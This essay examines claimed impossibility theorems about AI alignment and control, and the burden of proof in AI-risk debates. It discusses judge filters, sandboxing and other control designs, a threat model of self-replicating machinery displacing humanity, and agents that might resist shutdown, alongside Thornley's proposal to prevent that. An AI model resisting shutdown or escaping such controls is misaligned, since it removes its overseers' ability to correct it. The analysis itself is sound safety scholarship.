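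The size of the problem does not rule out such a proof either. An essay in Scientific American calls alignment, the attempt to make AI pursue the goals people intend, "a fool's errand" because of its scale, and illustrates the point with chess, which has far more possible positions than anyone could list. Yet we can prove without listing them that a bishop starting on a light square never reaches a dark one in any game, because it moves only diagonally.

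The proof about the heater also relies on bridging assumptions, namely that the adviser can affect the world only through the number it returns, that the heater works as instructed, and that 25 degrees is harmless to whoever is in the room. These are much harder to justify for a general-purpose AI. To prove that a language model never harms anyone, somebody would first need a mathematical definition of harm. CSER also concedes that complex programs can have consequences that nobody foresees in practice, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

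### Systems that must halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) developed this idea into a general proposal in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, and recommend building AI from parts that provably have the desired properties. In particular, they want every system to stop after a limited number of steps.

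An ordinary neural network already does this, because it performs a fixed amount of calculation for each input. An input of *L* bits has 2ᴸ possible values, and a computer could in principle test them all. Alignment is therefore decidable but intractable, because an input of only 1,000 bits has about 10³⁰¹ possible values. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest filtering the outputs with a "judge" program, which replaces any output it rejects with a harmless default. In one of their examples, which works like the heater, a network estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat, and a final step forces the result to lie between 0 and 1.

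Their title overstates the result, because the filter guarantees only that the judge approves of every output. They assume that somebody has already written a judge that captures what people want, and they call writing one the main difficulty in practice. In an earlier version, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues explain that a language model that always halts can become part of an agent that loops forever. A counter that ends the run can fix this, but a judge that looks at one output at a time may still approve a series of steps that are harmful only in combination. They also acknowledge that halting only makes alignment decidable and does not make a system aligned.

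In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replied that limiting systems to finite machines does not avoid the impossibility. Checking one finite machine is decidable, but Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in first-order logic, whether it holds in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita argued that an AI that rewrites itself needs a guarantee that holds across all finite structures, because nobody knows which machine it will become.

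The paper's main new theorem concerns a fixed rule that rewrites each program into its successor. If the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, then under some technical conditions no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the next rewrite will leave its safety unchanged. The proof applies Rice's theorem to that property.

A system can have a lasting safety certificate even if its behaviour never stops changing, though Gumbau Mezquita infers otherwise. Suppose a program sets a heater to 5 degrees today and rewrites itself every night to set it one degree higher, going back to 5 after it reaches 25. Its behaviour never stops changing, but the setting clearly always stays between 5 and 25, even if the same rewriting rule would make some other program unsafe. The theorem excludes only a method that works for all programs, which leaves open a proof about a particular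 one. Gumbau Mezquita does acknowledge that self-modifying systems need not be unsafe.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) has a similar gap. It claims to prove that misalignment is inevitable, arguing from Gödel and Turing that sufficiently powerful AI will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. But unpredictable behaviour need not be bad. Few people can predict a strong chess program's next move, but everyone can be sure it will be legal if the software rejects illegal moves. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* defines complete control as full predictability combined with obedience to safety requirements in every possible situation. Showing that full predictability is impossible does not rule out such obedience. Haider also cites the order "Disobey this order", which neither people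 nor AI can obey consistently because the order contradicts itself.

### The "Alignment Trap"

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) claims that it is logically impossible for AI built by machine learning to be both safe and highly capable. The argument starts from what Yao calls the Enumeration Paradox. People use machine learning because they cannot write down all the rules for behaving well. Yao argues that teaching a machine those rules would take examples from every context, which nobody could produce without already knowing the rules.

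This assumes that a learner needs examples of everything, but 90 examples were enough to learn the cutoff rule in the first section. Safety rules may be much harder to learn than a cutoff, but whether they are depends on the rules and the learner, not on logic alone.

Yao then offers five "pillars", which contain different amounts of mathematics.

| Claim | What the mathematics supports | What still needs evidence |
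|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are infinitely rare. | The boundary between safe and unsafe settings of a network is infinitely thin. | That all the safe settings lie on such a boundary |
| Nobody can check safety. | Checking an arbitrary network for harmful outputs is as hard as some famous intractable problems. | That the networks people want to check are among the hard ones |
| Learning about rare disasters takes too much data. | A one-in-a-million event takes about a million observations to appear once, on average. | That a system can learn safety only from real disasters |
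| The rules of safety do not fit into a network. | No network can store more information than its capacity allows. | That the rules exceed this capacity |
| Making a system more capable makes it less safe. | Very little, since the argument is in prose | That training for one usually reduces the other |

The first pillar, that safe systems have "measure zero", is wrong as a general theorem. A system that is safe by a clear margin remains safe after a small change to its settings, so safe systems can fill a region with positive measure even if the region's boundary has measure zero. In the heater program, every possible setting of the adviser is safe. Yao's own experiment also contradicts the claim. Of 50,000 randomly chosen simple systems, 186 (0.372 per cent) were below the chosen risk threshold. If safe systems had measure zero, random sampling would practically never find one.

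The second argument is the strongest. Yao argues that verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete, which means that no fast method works for every network unless P = NP. In a coNP problem, every "no" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly. Here that evidence is a single harmful input. This is a worst-case result, so it does not prevent engineers from choosing a network that is easy to check.

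Yao says the theorem still holds if society tolerates some errors, but it covers only tolerances below the smallest error rate a faulty network could have. If inputs have 100 bits and are all equally likely, one bad input gives an error rate of about 1 in 10³⁰. Yao thinks society will demand a rate of at most one in a billion, which is vastly higher, so the theorem does not cover it. Three billion random tests without a failure would support that rate with 95 per cent confidence, but only for inputs like those in the tests. Yao answers that very capable systems will tend to seek out extreme cases. This prediction may be true, but it is not part of the proof.

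Yao calls perfect safety "logically impossible" early on but later writes that the paper "is not a declaration of impossibility". The second statement is closer to what the mathematics supports.

### Control over centuries

Another argument concerns the very long term. Its proponents, who include the researcher Forrest Landry, think that the problem of controlling general AI may be unsolvable and not merely unsolved. They have in mind machinery that learns, no longer needs people and makes its own replacement parts. The argument goes roughly as follows:

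1. To control its effects on the world, such machinery has to detect, predict and correct them. It can do this for only a small share of them.
2. Some of the other effects help the parts that cause them to survive or multiply, so those parts become more common.
3. Machines and people need different conditions. Silicon for chips, for example, melts at about 1,400 degrees Celsius, a temperature that no living thing survives.
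4. Over time, the machinery therefore changes the planet to suit itself, until people can no longer live there.

None of these steps is a theorem. Proponents list dozens of known limits on measurement, prediction and control that might be relevant, but they have not derived the conclusion from these limits. The second step comes closest, because it follows from the logic of natural selection if parts vary, pass on their variations and multiply at different rates as a result. Whether future machinery would meet these conditions, and how quickly it would change, are empirical questions. Landry's estimate that extinction across the ecosystem would take less than 500 years is calculated from guessed inputs.

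The argument also needs a reason why partial control would not be enough. Dutch engineers cannot control the waves of the North Sea, but their dikes keep the water out. Proponents recognise that the question is whether people can achieve as much control as they need, but nobody has measured either amount. Critics add that an AI that cared about people would notice harmful changes and stop them. Proponents reply that its ability to notice them would also be limited, but whether that matters depends on how limited it would be.

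Some proponents go further and claim that human extinction becomes practically certain in the long run. This would follow if the yearly risk never fell below some fixed level above zero, just as LeCun's conclusion about long answers would follow from a constant error rate. But the risk might fall. If it starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, the total risk never reaches 2 per cent. To prove that extinction is practically certain, proponents would have to rule out such a decline.

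### Must advanced agents maximise expected utility?

Some people who worry about AI also cite theorems to predict how advanced systems will behave. They argue that advanced agents will maximise expected utility, because any agent that does not is open to exploitation and advanced agents will not let themselves be exploited. Many add that an agent that maximises expected utility would pursue its goals relentlessly.

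The usual illustration is a "money pump". Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent to swap a fruit for one it prefers. It starts with an apple and pays a cent to swap it for a cherry. It pays another cent to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. It now has an apple again but is three cents poorer, and a trader can repeat this until the agent has no money left.

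The best-known theorem is one that John von Neumann, the author of the proof about hidden variables, published with Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. It assumes that an agent's preferences meet four conditions:

- **Completeness.** Given any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If it prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C*, it prefers *A* to *C*.
- **Continuity.** If it prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C*, some gamble between *A* and *C* is exactly as good as *B*.
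- **Independence.** Mixing the same third option into two gambles, with the same probability, does not change which one it prefers.

There is then a way to give every outcome *x* a number *u*(*x*), called its utility, such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher value of

*p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂) + …

where the *p*'s are the probabilities of the outcomes. The theorem does not mention exploitation. It shows what follows from the four conditions, and people use money pumps to argue that a sensible agent must meet them.

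The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in 2023 that such theorems do not show that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid exploitation. He focused on completeness, the assumption that an agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. Many people have no preference between a career in medicine and one in music, and adding 100 dollars a year to the medical salary would not change that. If they were indifferent, the extra 100 dollars would make them prefer medicine, so their preferences are incomplete.

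A gap seems to make exploitation possible. Someone with the better-paid medical job might swap it for the musical one, then swap that for the medical job without the extra 100 dollars, and end up worse off than at the start. Thornley proposes a rule of never choosing an option that is worse than one already turned down. After giving up the better-paid medical job, the person would refuse the worse-paid one and remain a musician. The rule blocks this kind of exploitation without filling the gap.

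Philosophers and AI researchers have made two main replies. Johan Gustafsson, who wrote a book on money pumps, holds that rational choices depend only on what can still happen, so past offers should not matter. But this is a view about rationality, and a machine could easily keep a list of offers it has refused.

John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in 2023 that an agent with gaps in its preferences will often have a reason to fill them. Such an agent resembles a committee that acts only when all its members agree. Suppose a committee of two will be offered one of two equally likely trades. One would give the first member 3 points and take 1 from the second, and the other would do the reverse. The committee would refuse either trade, because one member would lose. If the members agreed in advance to accept whichever trade came up, each would gain 1 point on average. This is a stronger reply,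 because the agent would do better by its own standards. But it works only if the agent can bind itself in advance and the available trades offer such a bargain.

An agent that maximises expected utility need not be dangerous. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in 2018 that any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that gives 1 point for doing exactly what the agent does and 0 for anything else. Even a robot that only twitches maximises utility in this sense. Predicting that an agent will pursue a goal relentlessly therefore requires further premises about what it wants and how training shaped it. People often violate the four conditions but seldom lose everything to clever traders. Advanced AI agents might face more determined traders, but how training would then change the agents' preferences is an empirical question.

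Thornley has also proposed using the gap. An agent with no preference between running for a shorter and a longer time would have no reason to give anything up for either, so it might not resist being switched off.

### Which requirement to relax

Thornley's proposal uses a theorem as design guidance. If no system can meet a set of conditions, designers can choose which one to give up. Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), turns this into a method. It presents 16 impossibility results about AI, each with a boundary, the consequences of crossing it and a rule for designers. One result concerns systems that answer questions in several stages, such as searching for documents and then writing a reply. No single score can show which stage caused an error, so the rule is to use at least as many independent measures as there are stages.

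Gumbau Mezquita lists several designs for safety and what each sacrifices. The table combines that list with the filter from Melo and colleagues and the small error rate that Alfonseca and colleagues mention.

| Design | What designers give up |
|---|---|
| The system may change itself only in ways from a short, fixed list. | Some self-improvement |
| The system must prove that an action is safe before taking it. | Safe actions that have no short proof |
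| A judge replaces outputs that it disapproves of. | Some useful answers, and speed |
| The system plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. | Long-term foresight |
| The system has no access to networks or machinery. | Most of what it could do in the world |
| Developers rely on statistical tests. | Certainty |

Some of these designs sacrifice much more than others. A company would lose little by limiting a heater to 25 degrees, but it could lose most of a system's value by cutting the system off from the world. The theorems do not determine which sacrifice is worth making. For some purposes every available sacrifice may be unacceptable, so Guo's claim that every fundamental limit of AI is also a design rule is too optimistic. The thesis also shows that such rules are hard to combine. Of six possible combinations across its main subject areas, Guo proved one, reported an obstacle to another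 and left four open.

### When one failure could be catastrophic

A theorem that rules out a guarantee of safety does not establish how likely a disaster is. A system with a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing a disaster and one with a 90 per cent chance both lack a guarantee. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people use billions of programs without formal proof of safety, and that this has worked well enough so far. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

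Their doubt is reasonable, because people have made ordinary software reliable largely by letting it fail and then repairing it. That method doesn't work if the first serious failure is irreversible. Testing in advance gives only limited assurance. If a system passes 1,000 realistic tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 0.3 per cent, which would mean 3,000 failures in a million uses. Even a very low rate can produce many failures when a system acts often. Yao calculates that an AI that makes 1,000 decisions a second and fails once in a billion decisions would fail about every 11.6 days. Most such failures might be harmless, but if each one were a catastrophe, that rate would be far too high.

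The lack of a general checker is therefore a problem for anyone who hoped to build powerful systems first and verify them afterwards. It is less of a problem for designers who keep the dangerous parts of a system simple enough to prove things about, as in the heater program. Where they cannot do this, the theorem gives no reason to think a disaster is likely, but they will need much stronger evidence of safety than they would for a translation app.

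## Who has to prove what when a theorem is cited?

When a theorem leaves open whether a system is safe, somebody still has to supply the missing evidence, and each side usually thinks the other should. Lawyers call this duty the burden of proof. If the side that bears it does not produce enough evidence, the other side wins. Courts need such a rule because they have to reach a verdict even when the evidence is poor. A criminal court, for example, acquits if the prosecution has not proved guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

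The philosopher Richard Whately applied the idea of a burden of proof to argument in general in 1828. He thought that existing institutions enjoy a presumption in their favour, so people who want to change them have to give their reasons first. In 2007 the psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford pointed out that courts, unlike participants in most other debates, have to reach a decision. People discussing a scientific question can become more or less confident in a claim, and they don't have to treat it as false until the evidence for it passes some threshold.

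### Asserting, believing and acting

Debaters often run three burdens together. Suppose a dinner guest announces that the mushrooms in the stew are poisonous.

- **Assertion.** The guest wants the others to accept a claim, so the guest should give reasons if somebody asks. If the cook replies that the mushrooms are safe, the cook has made a claim too and has the same duty.
- **Belief.** Everyone at the table, including those who have kept quiet, should be as confident as the evidence warrants. If the guest gives no reasons, this does not make the mushrooms safe.
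- **Action.** Everyone has to decide whether to eat. If missing dinner is a loss of 1 and being poisoned is a loss of 1,000, it makes sense to refuse the stew once the chance of poison exceeds 1 in 1,000.

A guest who thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the mushrooms are poisonous should not announce that they are, but is right not to eat them. In debates about AI, people often treat a failure to meet one burden of proof as if it met another. Some argue that nobody has proved AI dangerous, so it is probably harmless and precautions are unnecessary. Others argue that nobody has proved AI safe, so it will cause a disaster. Neither conclusion follows from the lack of a proof.

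### Häggström against Lappin and Dubhashi

Researchers in Gothenburg, Sweden, had an unusually explicit dispute about the burden of proof. In May 2016, Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi, who work on language and computing, gave a seminar there on the real and imagined dangers of AI. They attacked two books that warn about superintelligence, one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and one by the mathematician Olle Häggström. This account of what they said comes from Häggström's reply, a 2017 blog post.

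According to Häggström, all three agreed that superintelligence is possible in principle. They thought that intelligence arises from physical processes, and that evolution is unlikely to have produced the best possible arrangement of matter when it produced the human brain. They disagreed about whether people could build something much better within a century or so. Häggström put this as a choice between two hypotheses:

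- **H1.** Superintelligence is hard, and human technology will not achieve it by 2100, except perhaps by extreme luck.
- **H2.** Superintelligence is relatively easy, and human technology can achieve it by 2100 if progress continues unhampered.

According to Häggström, Lappin and Dubhashi took H1 to be correct until somebody refuted it by building a superintelligent machine, and set aside all other evidence for H2 as showing "mere logical possibility". That evidence included the inventor Ray Kurzweil's proposal to scan a human brain and copy its computational structure to faster hardware. Häggström writes that they dismissed the whole proposal after mentioning a single potential complication.

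Häggström thought that this demand misused an idea of the philosopher Karl Popper. One black swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are white, but no number of white swans can prove it. In his view, Lappin and Dubhashi were treating designs for superintelligence like black swans, so that H1 would stand until somebody produced one. He coined the word "vulgopopperian" for people who find such an asymmetry whenever it favours their preferred hypothesis and then leave nearly the whole burden of proof to the other side.

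Häggström then imagined an opposite vulgopopperian, who dislikes H1 and argues that if superintelligence is out of reach, there must be a concrete obstacle that nobody can get round. It might be a theorem showing that the only way to find a superintelligent program is to search blindly through an astronomical number of candidates. Until somebody proves that such an obstacle exists, the opposite vulgopopperian accepts H2 and dismisses the arguments for H1 as mere logical possibility. Häggström considered this demand for proof just as arbitrary as the original vulgopopperian's, and recommended treating the two hypotheses symmetrically.

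He was right about both demands. A working superintelligence would prove H2, but weaker evidence can also make H2 more or less likely, as with any other forecast. Demanding a working machine also doesn't help anyone judge whether building one would be wise, because the evidence would arrive only after somebody had built it. The opposite demand, for an impossibility theorem, is mistaken because a project can fail even if no theorem rules it out. For example, nobody has proved that people can't settle on Venus by 2100, but it would be rash to expect that they will.

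Two sides can have the same burden of proof without their claims being equally probable, however, and Häggström did not claim otherwise. If someone gave superintelligence a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2100 only because there are two hypotheses, the same reasoning would give it a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2050. This would absurdly imply that it had no chance of first arriving between those dates. The probabilities have to be based on evidence about how difficult superintelligence is to build.

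Lappin and Dubhashi offered evidence of this kind in their article in *Communications of the ACM*, a computer science magazine, in February 2017. The article does not demand that anybody build a superintelligence first. It gives several reasons for doubt:

- Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, concerns hardware and says little about progress in AI.
- Nearly all the recent advances depended on large collections of labelled examples, although most data have no labels.
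- The advances were in narrow tasks such as image recognition, and none of the systems improved itself in a loop.
- Researchers had essentially mapped a nematode worm's nervous system by 2006 but still understood little about how it works, so a complete scan of a human brain might not enable anyone to reproduce human thought.

They concluded that the probability of runaway superintelligence was "exceedingly small, at least within the foreseeable future", and wrote in the same sentence that a meaningful estimate is difficult to compute. The two statements are compatible. The chance that a particular priest will become pope is clearly small, even though nobody can calculate it. But a claim that a probability is tiny needs as much support as a claim that it is large, and their reasons supported only "not soon, with these methods". Two of those reasons are also outdated. Language models learn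 mostly from unlabelled text and can converse on almost any subject, and one of them, Claude, helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

Lappin and Dubhashi added that most leading AI researchers shared their view. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, objected that this misrepresents what researchers think and is irrelevant anyway, because facts aren't established by voting. The evidence on the first point is mixed. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, writes that only a minority of AI researchers, though not a trivial one, endorse the idea of runaway self-improvement. He also cites two surveys in which the median respondent gave human-level AI an even chance within about 40 years. Most researchers may therefore have doubted runaway self-improvement without thinking its probability exceedingly small. Yampolskiy's second point goes too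 far, because informed opinion is evidence even when it isn't proof. He relies on such opinion himself when he defines "AI risk denial" as doubt that contradicts a scientific consensus.

Nobody can prepare for every logically possible threat. In the published article, Lappin and Dubhashi therefore wanted a good estimate of the risk, and enough understanding of the technology to know what response would be useful, before acting. They thought that climate change and gene editing met these conditions and that superintelligence did not. This is a sensible way to choose between well-understood threats. When a threat is poorly understood, failing these conditions may be a reason to fund research into it, and Lappin and Dubhashi praise work that grounds safety concerns in real machine learning.

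The quarrel continued on Facebook, where somebody asked Dubhashi whether he and Lappin had considered that H2 might matter even if its probability was small, because so much was at stake. Dubhashi answered sarcastically that they had also ignored the chance of a black hole appearing at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, and destroying the world. Häggström replied that physicists had examined that risk. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano showed that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. If the resulting black holes were dangerous, they would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Häggström knew of no comparable study of superintelligence.

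Dubhashi then asked whether people must work out the probability of every crazy scenario before calling other problems more pressing. They do not, but anyone who ranks problems needs at least a rough idea of how likely each is. A quick look is enough for most strange scenarios. Superintelligence deserves a longer one, if only because several large companies now say they intend to build it.

### Do strong claims need strong evidence?

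Thorstad puts the burden of proof on people who expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves until they are far more intelligent than any person. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, and doubts only the speed and length of the growth that is supposed to follow. He describes a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. At a steady 2 per cent a year, the same thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years.

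Growth that looks explosive often slows down. Thorstad mentions a 1960 study of world population by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues. Its curve fitted past growth well and reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date they put in the title. That date passed three weeks ago, with the world's population at a little over 8 billion.

Thorstad therefore applies the slogan that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, by which he means that a claim with a low prior probability needs strong evidence before anyone should believe it. A prior probability, or prior, is the chance that somebody gives a claim before considering the evidence in question. Suppose a claim has a prior of 1 in 1,000, and somebody finds evidence that is 100 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds rise from 1:999 to 100:999, so the claim now has a chance of about 9 per cent. The same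 evidence would raise a claim from 50 per cent to 99 per cent.

On this reading, the burden of proof follows from the prior, and the dispute is about whether the prior should be low. Thorstad argues that it should, because good ideas tend to become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Between 1971 and 2014, for example, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of 18, and the industry kept Moore's law going only by using far more money and labour. Other writers find the claim less extraordinary. They point out that world economic growth accelerated over most of recorded history, roughly along the kind of curve that Thorstad considers implausible, and that AI systems could supply the additional research labour. Both sides are giving evidence about the prior, which is more useful than repeating the slogan.

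The slogan also appears in arguments that lack such reasons. *Why They Disagree (2025)* sets out the investor Marc Andreessen's case against existential risk from AI as a list of premises, and marks each as explicit or implicit. Andreessen states openly that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. His argument also depends on the premise that AI risk is an extraordinary claim, which the paper marks as implicit. Someone who notes that capable species have often displaced less capable ones might regard AI risk as an ordinary claim. The slogan can also be used against sceptics, because the claim that no machine of any design will ever match people covers all future engineering.

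Van Rooij and colleagues, who proved the Ingenia Theorem, put a different burden on people who call human-level AI inevitable. They treat building such a system as a search through a space of possibilities. They argue that anyone who says the search is bound to succeed has to prove that some method can find the target in a realistic amount of time, and that they have this method. They are right that nobody has done so, and AI companies would do well to avoid the word "inevitable".

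But hardly any claim about technology could meet this standard. An engineer needs no theorem to be nearly certain that a bridge will be finished. A forecaster who gives human-level AI a 70 per cent chance by 2040 has not called it inevitable, so the forecast doesn't need a proof, only evidence that supports 70 per cent. Showing that an outcome is not inevitable also does not show that it is unlikely.

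### Burdens on people who build AI

Yampolskiy is concerned with what should be done about AI, and he puts the burden of proof on developers. He argues that makers of AI, like makers of any other product, have to show that what they sell is safe. A company that wants to sell a new medicine already has to test it first, because it profits from the sale, knows most about the product and can best afford the tests.

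Deciding who bears the burden of proof doesn't settle how much evidence is needed to meet it. Regulators accept medicines based on clinical trials, which leave some doubt. Yampolskiy wants developers to show that an AI will be safe whatever its capability, however people modify it, and wherever and for however long they use it. He compares this to showing that a particular pit bull is safe to everyone, which he calls impractical, and concedes that at best we can show some probability of safe behaviour above zero. By his own account, no developer could meet the standard. Applied strictly, it would prohibit advanced AI, and anyone who wants that should defend it as a prohibition. A standard set at an acceptable level of risk would still leave the burden with the developer.

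He also argues that even the tiniest probability of superintelligence becomes overwhelming if it is multiplied by "the infinite value of the Universe", which would make evidence almost unnecessary. But the same argument applies to every action that has any chance of affecting the future. For example, there is a tiny chance that delaying AI would leave people unable to stop an asteroid, and multiplying that chance by infinity gives the opposite advice. To choose between actions, people need finite losses and reasonably well-supported probabilities.

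Proponents of the argument about control over centuries make a similar demand of safety researchers. They argue that nobody should rely on the claim that control is possible in principle until it has been derived from sound premises, and they compare the search for safe AI to the search for a perpetual motion machine. They also suggest spending a small share of safety research money on investigating whether the problem has no solution, which is a good idea because either result would be valuable. The demand for a derivation is fair to make of anyone who asserts that control is possible. But if nobody has proved control either possible or impossible, the question is open, and the proponents' own claim that extinction is practically certain needs a separate defence.

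The best-known attempt to assign the burden by public agreement is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. The institute, a nonprofit organisation concerned with risks from technology, launched it on 22 October 2025, with signatories who included Prince Harry, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, as Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. It has since gathered more than 71,000 signatures. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to remain in force until two conditions hold:

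1. There is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".
2. There is "strong public buy-in".

Supporters of the statement only have to think that the risk from superintelligence is too great to take before more is known. They do not need a theorem showing that superintelligence is uncontrollable, because the statement does not assert that it is. Someone who rejects every impossibility argument about AI safety could consistently sign it, and a gap in one of those arguments is no reason to withdraw a signature.

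The statement also requires consensus rather than proof, which makes the first condition possible to meet but hard to apply. It does not specify whose agreement counts or how broad it has to be. The institute's release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes signatories who seem to have different standards in mind. The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes the proposal as simply requiring "adequate safety measures". The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio wants systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", a condition that even ordinary tools such as cars and kitchen knives do not meet. The actor Stephen Fry believes that superintelligence is by definition beyond our control. If he is right, the first condition could never be met and the prohibition would be permanent.

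The release also reports an American poll in which 64 per cent of respondents wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The poll supports the institute's allocation of the burden of proof as a public preference, but it is not evidence about the risk itself.

A policy needs more support than a prediction. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions (2026)* examines the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and a draft treaty that would ban superintelligence. The book's main claim is about what would happen if somebody built such a system. The case for adopting a treaty also depends on the claims that a treaty is the best way to avert the predicted catastrophe and that governments have to adopt it now, which the book argues for much less fully.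 A person could therefore accept the prediction but prefer another remedy, or doubt the prediction but support the treaty as insurance.

The philosopher Max More's "proactionary principle" assigns the burden of proof to people who propose restrictions, whereas the precautionary principle assigns it to people who propose a risky activity. Each principle rests on a judgement about which mistake would be worse, so no experiment can show which is correct. That judgement is easier to debate when people state it openly and estimate the loss from each mistake.

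### Priors instead of burdens

Some participants in the debate about pausing AI development want to drop the phrase "burden of proof" and have people state their priors, with reasons. They complain that assigning the burden to one side ends the conversation, because it leaves the other side with nothing to do. It also hides what people are comparing AI to. Someone who regards AI as one more new technology will start with a low estimate of the danger, since most technologies have done more good than harm, while someone who compares it to an approaching asteroid will start with a high one. Others may prefer to start from surveys of experts. Stating priors makes these comparisons explicit, so people can argue about which one fits.

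Critics of this proposal object that if everyone merely states a prior, a man who reports seeing a unicorn can reply that his is high and that both views are equally valid. But a prior needs reasons too, and he has to explain why people have photographed animals for well over a century without producing a picture of a unicorn. "The burden of proof is on you" is then shorthand for saying that the available evidence is heavily against him.

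Strong evidence also makes the starting point matter less. Suppose one person gives a claim a 1 per cent chance of being true and another gives it 50 per cent. Evidence that favours the claim by 100 to 1 moves them to about 50 and 99 per cent, and a second, independent piece of equal strength moves both to at least 99 per cent. Such evidence is scarce for superintelligence, so people with different priors will continue to disagree for some time, though they will know why.

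This proposal is an improvement for questions of belief, but it does not replace the other two burdens. Anyone who publishes the claim that mathematics forbids human-level AI still has to defend it, regardless of anyone's prior, and a government choosing a policy needs estimates of losses as well as probabilities.

### How a theorem moves the burden

A person who claims that AI can never do something has the initial burden of giving reasons. A correct proof meets part of this burden. Critics can no longer call the claim a mere intuition, and to reject the theorem itself, they have to find an error in the proof. They can't reasonably dismiss it by pointing out that sceptics of technology have often been wrong.

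The proof covers only the formal model, so whoever cites it has to state the bridging assumptions and give evidence that they hold for the systems in question. The citer has this duty because the citer is claiming that the theorem applies. Critics should not have to guess which assumptions the argument uses and refute each possibility in turn. Anyone who extends the claim to methods that do not yet exist has to support that extension too. For example, Landgrebe and Smith's conjecture that nobody will ever find the mathematics for complex systems needs evidence beyond their survey of known methods.

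Once the assumptions are stated, a critic who still rejects the conclusion has to identify a particular step or assumption that fails or lacks support. Guerzhoy's *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) does this well. It objects to the use of one symbol, *D*, whose meaning shifts from human behaviour to any distribution. Van Rooij and colleagues can answer such a specific objection by supplying the missing assumption about human behaviour and defending it.

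Someone who disputes what a theorem is cited to prove can give a counterexample instead of identifying the flaw in the argument. Bohm's theory showed that von Neumann's theorem does not exclude all hidden variables, even to physicists who could not tell which assumption was wrong. Likewise, if a theorem is cited to show that no language model can do a task, and a language model does it, something in the argument is wrong.

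A gap in the argument from a theorem to a claim about AI removes the theorem's support for the claim, but it does not prove the opposite. For example, a flaw in an argument that AI cannot be made safe is not evidence that any particular AI is safe. If a critic finds such a gap, belief in the claim should return to about where it was before anyone cited the theorem.

Repeated failures to prove a claim can count slightly against it. Suppose a claim of impossibility has a 20 per cent chance of being true, and that if it were true, mathematicians would have had a 10 per cent chance of proving it by now. If they have not, the chance falls to

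(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.18

or 18 per cent. The fall is small because most true claims about complicated machines would be very hard to prove. It would be larger for a claim that able people had tried to prove for decades with suitable methods.

### A worked example

A rough calculation shows how the burdens combine. The numbers are invented. Suppose somebody cites a new theorem to show that AI can never do a certain thing, and a careful reader estimates three chances:

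- The proof is right, with a chance of 0.95.
- If so, its definitions fit what people mean by the words in the conclusion, with a chance of 0.5.
- If both of these hold, its assumptions are true of real systems, with a chance of 0.4.

The theorem settles the matter only if all three are true, and the chance of that is

0.95 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.19

In the remaining 81 per cent of cases the theorem does not settle anything, and the reader has to fall back on other evidence. Suppose that this other evidence gives the claim a 20 per cent chance. The reader's belief in the claim should then be

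0.19 + 0.81 × 0.20 ≈ 0.35

The theorem has raised the reader's confidence from 20 to about 35 per cent. That increase deserves attention, but 35 per cent is far below the certainty that "mathematically proved" suggests. The next table changes one estimate at a time.

| Change | Chance that the theorem settles the matter | Belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 35% |
| A proof checker removes all doubt about the proof. | 20% | 36% |
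| Better definitions raise the chance of a fit from 0.5 to 0.9. | 34% | 47% |
| Experiments raise the chance that the assumptions hold from 0.4 to 0.8. | 38% | 50% |
| A critic shows that one of the assumptions is false. | 0% | 20% |

Checking the proof by computer adds less than one percentage point, because the proof was never the main source of doubt. Work on the definitions or the assumptions adds 12 to 15 points, so an author who wants to convince sceptics should spend most of the effort there.

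The estimates also have to agree with one another. If all three conditions hold, the claim is true, so it is inconsistent to give the conditions a 19 per cent chance of all holding and the claim a 2 per cent chance of being true. A reader with strong independent evidence against the claim can treat it as evidence that one of the conditions fails, usually an assumption, and should then lower the estimate for that assumption before multiplying.

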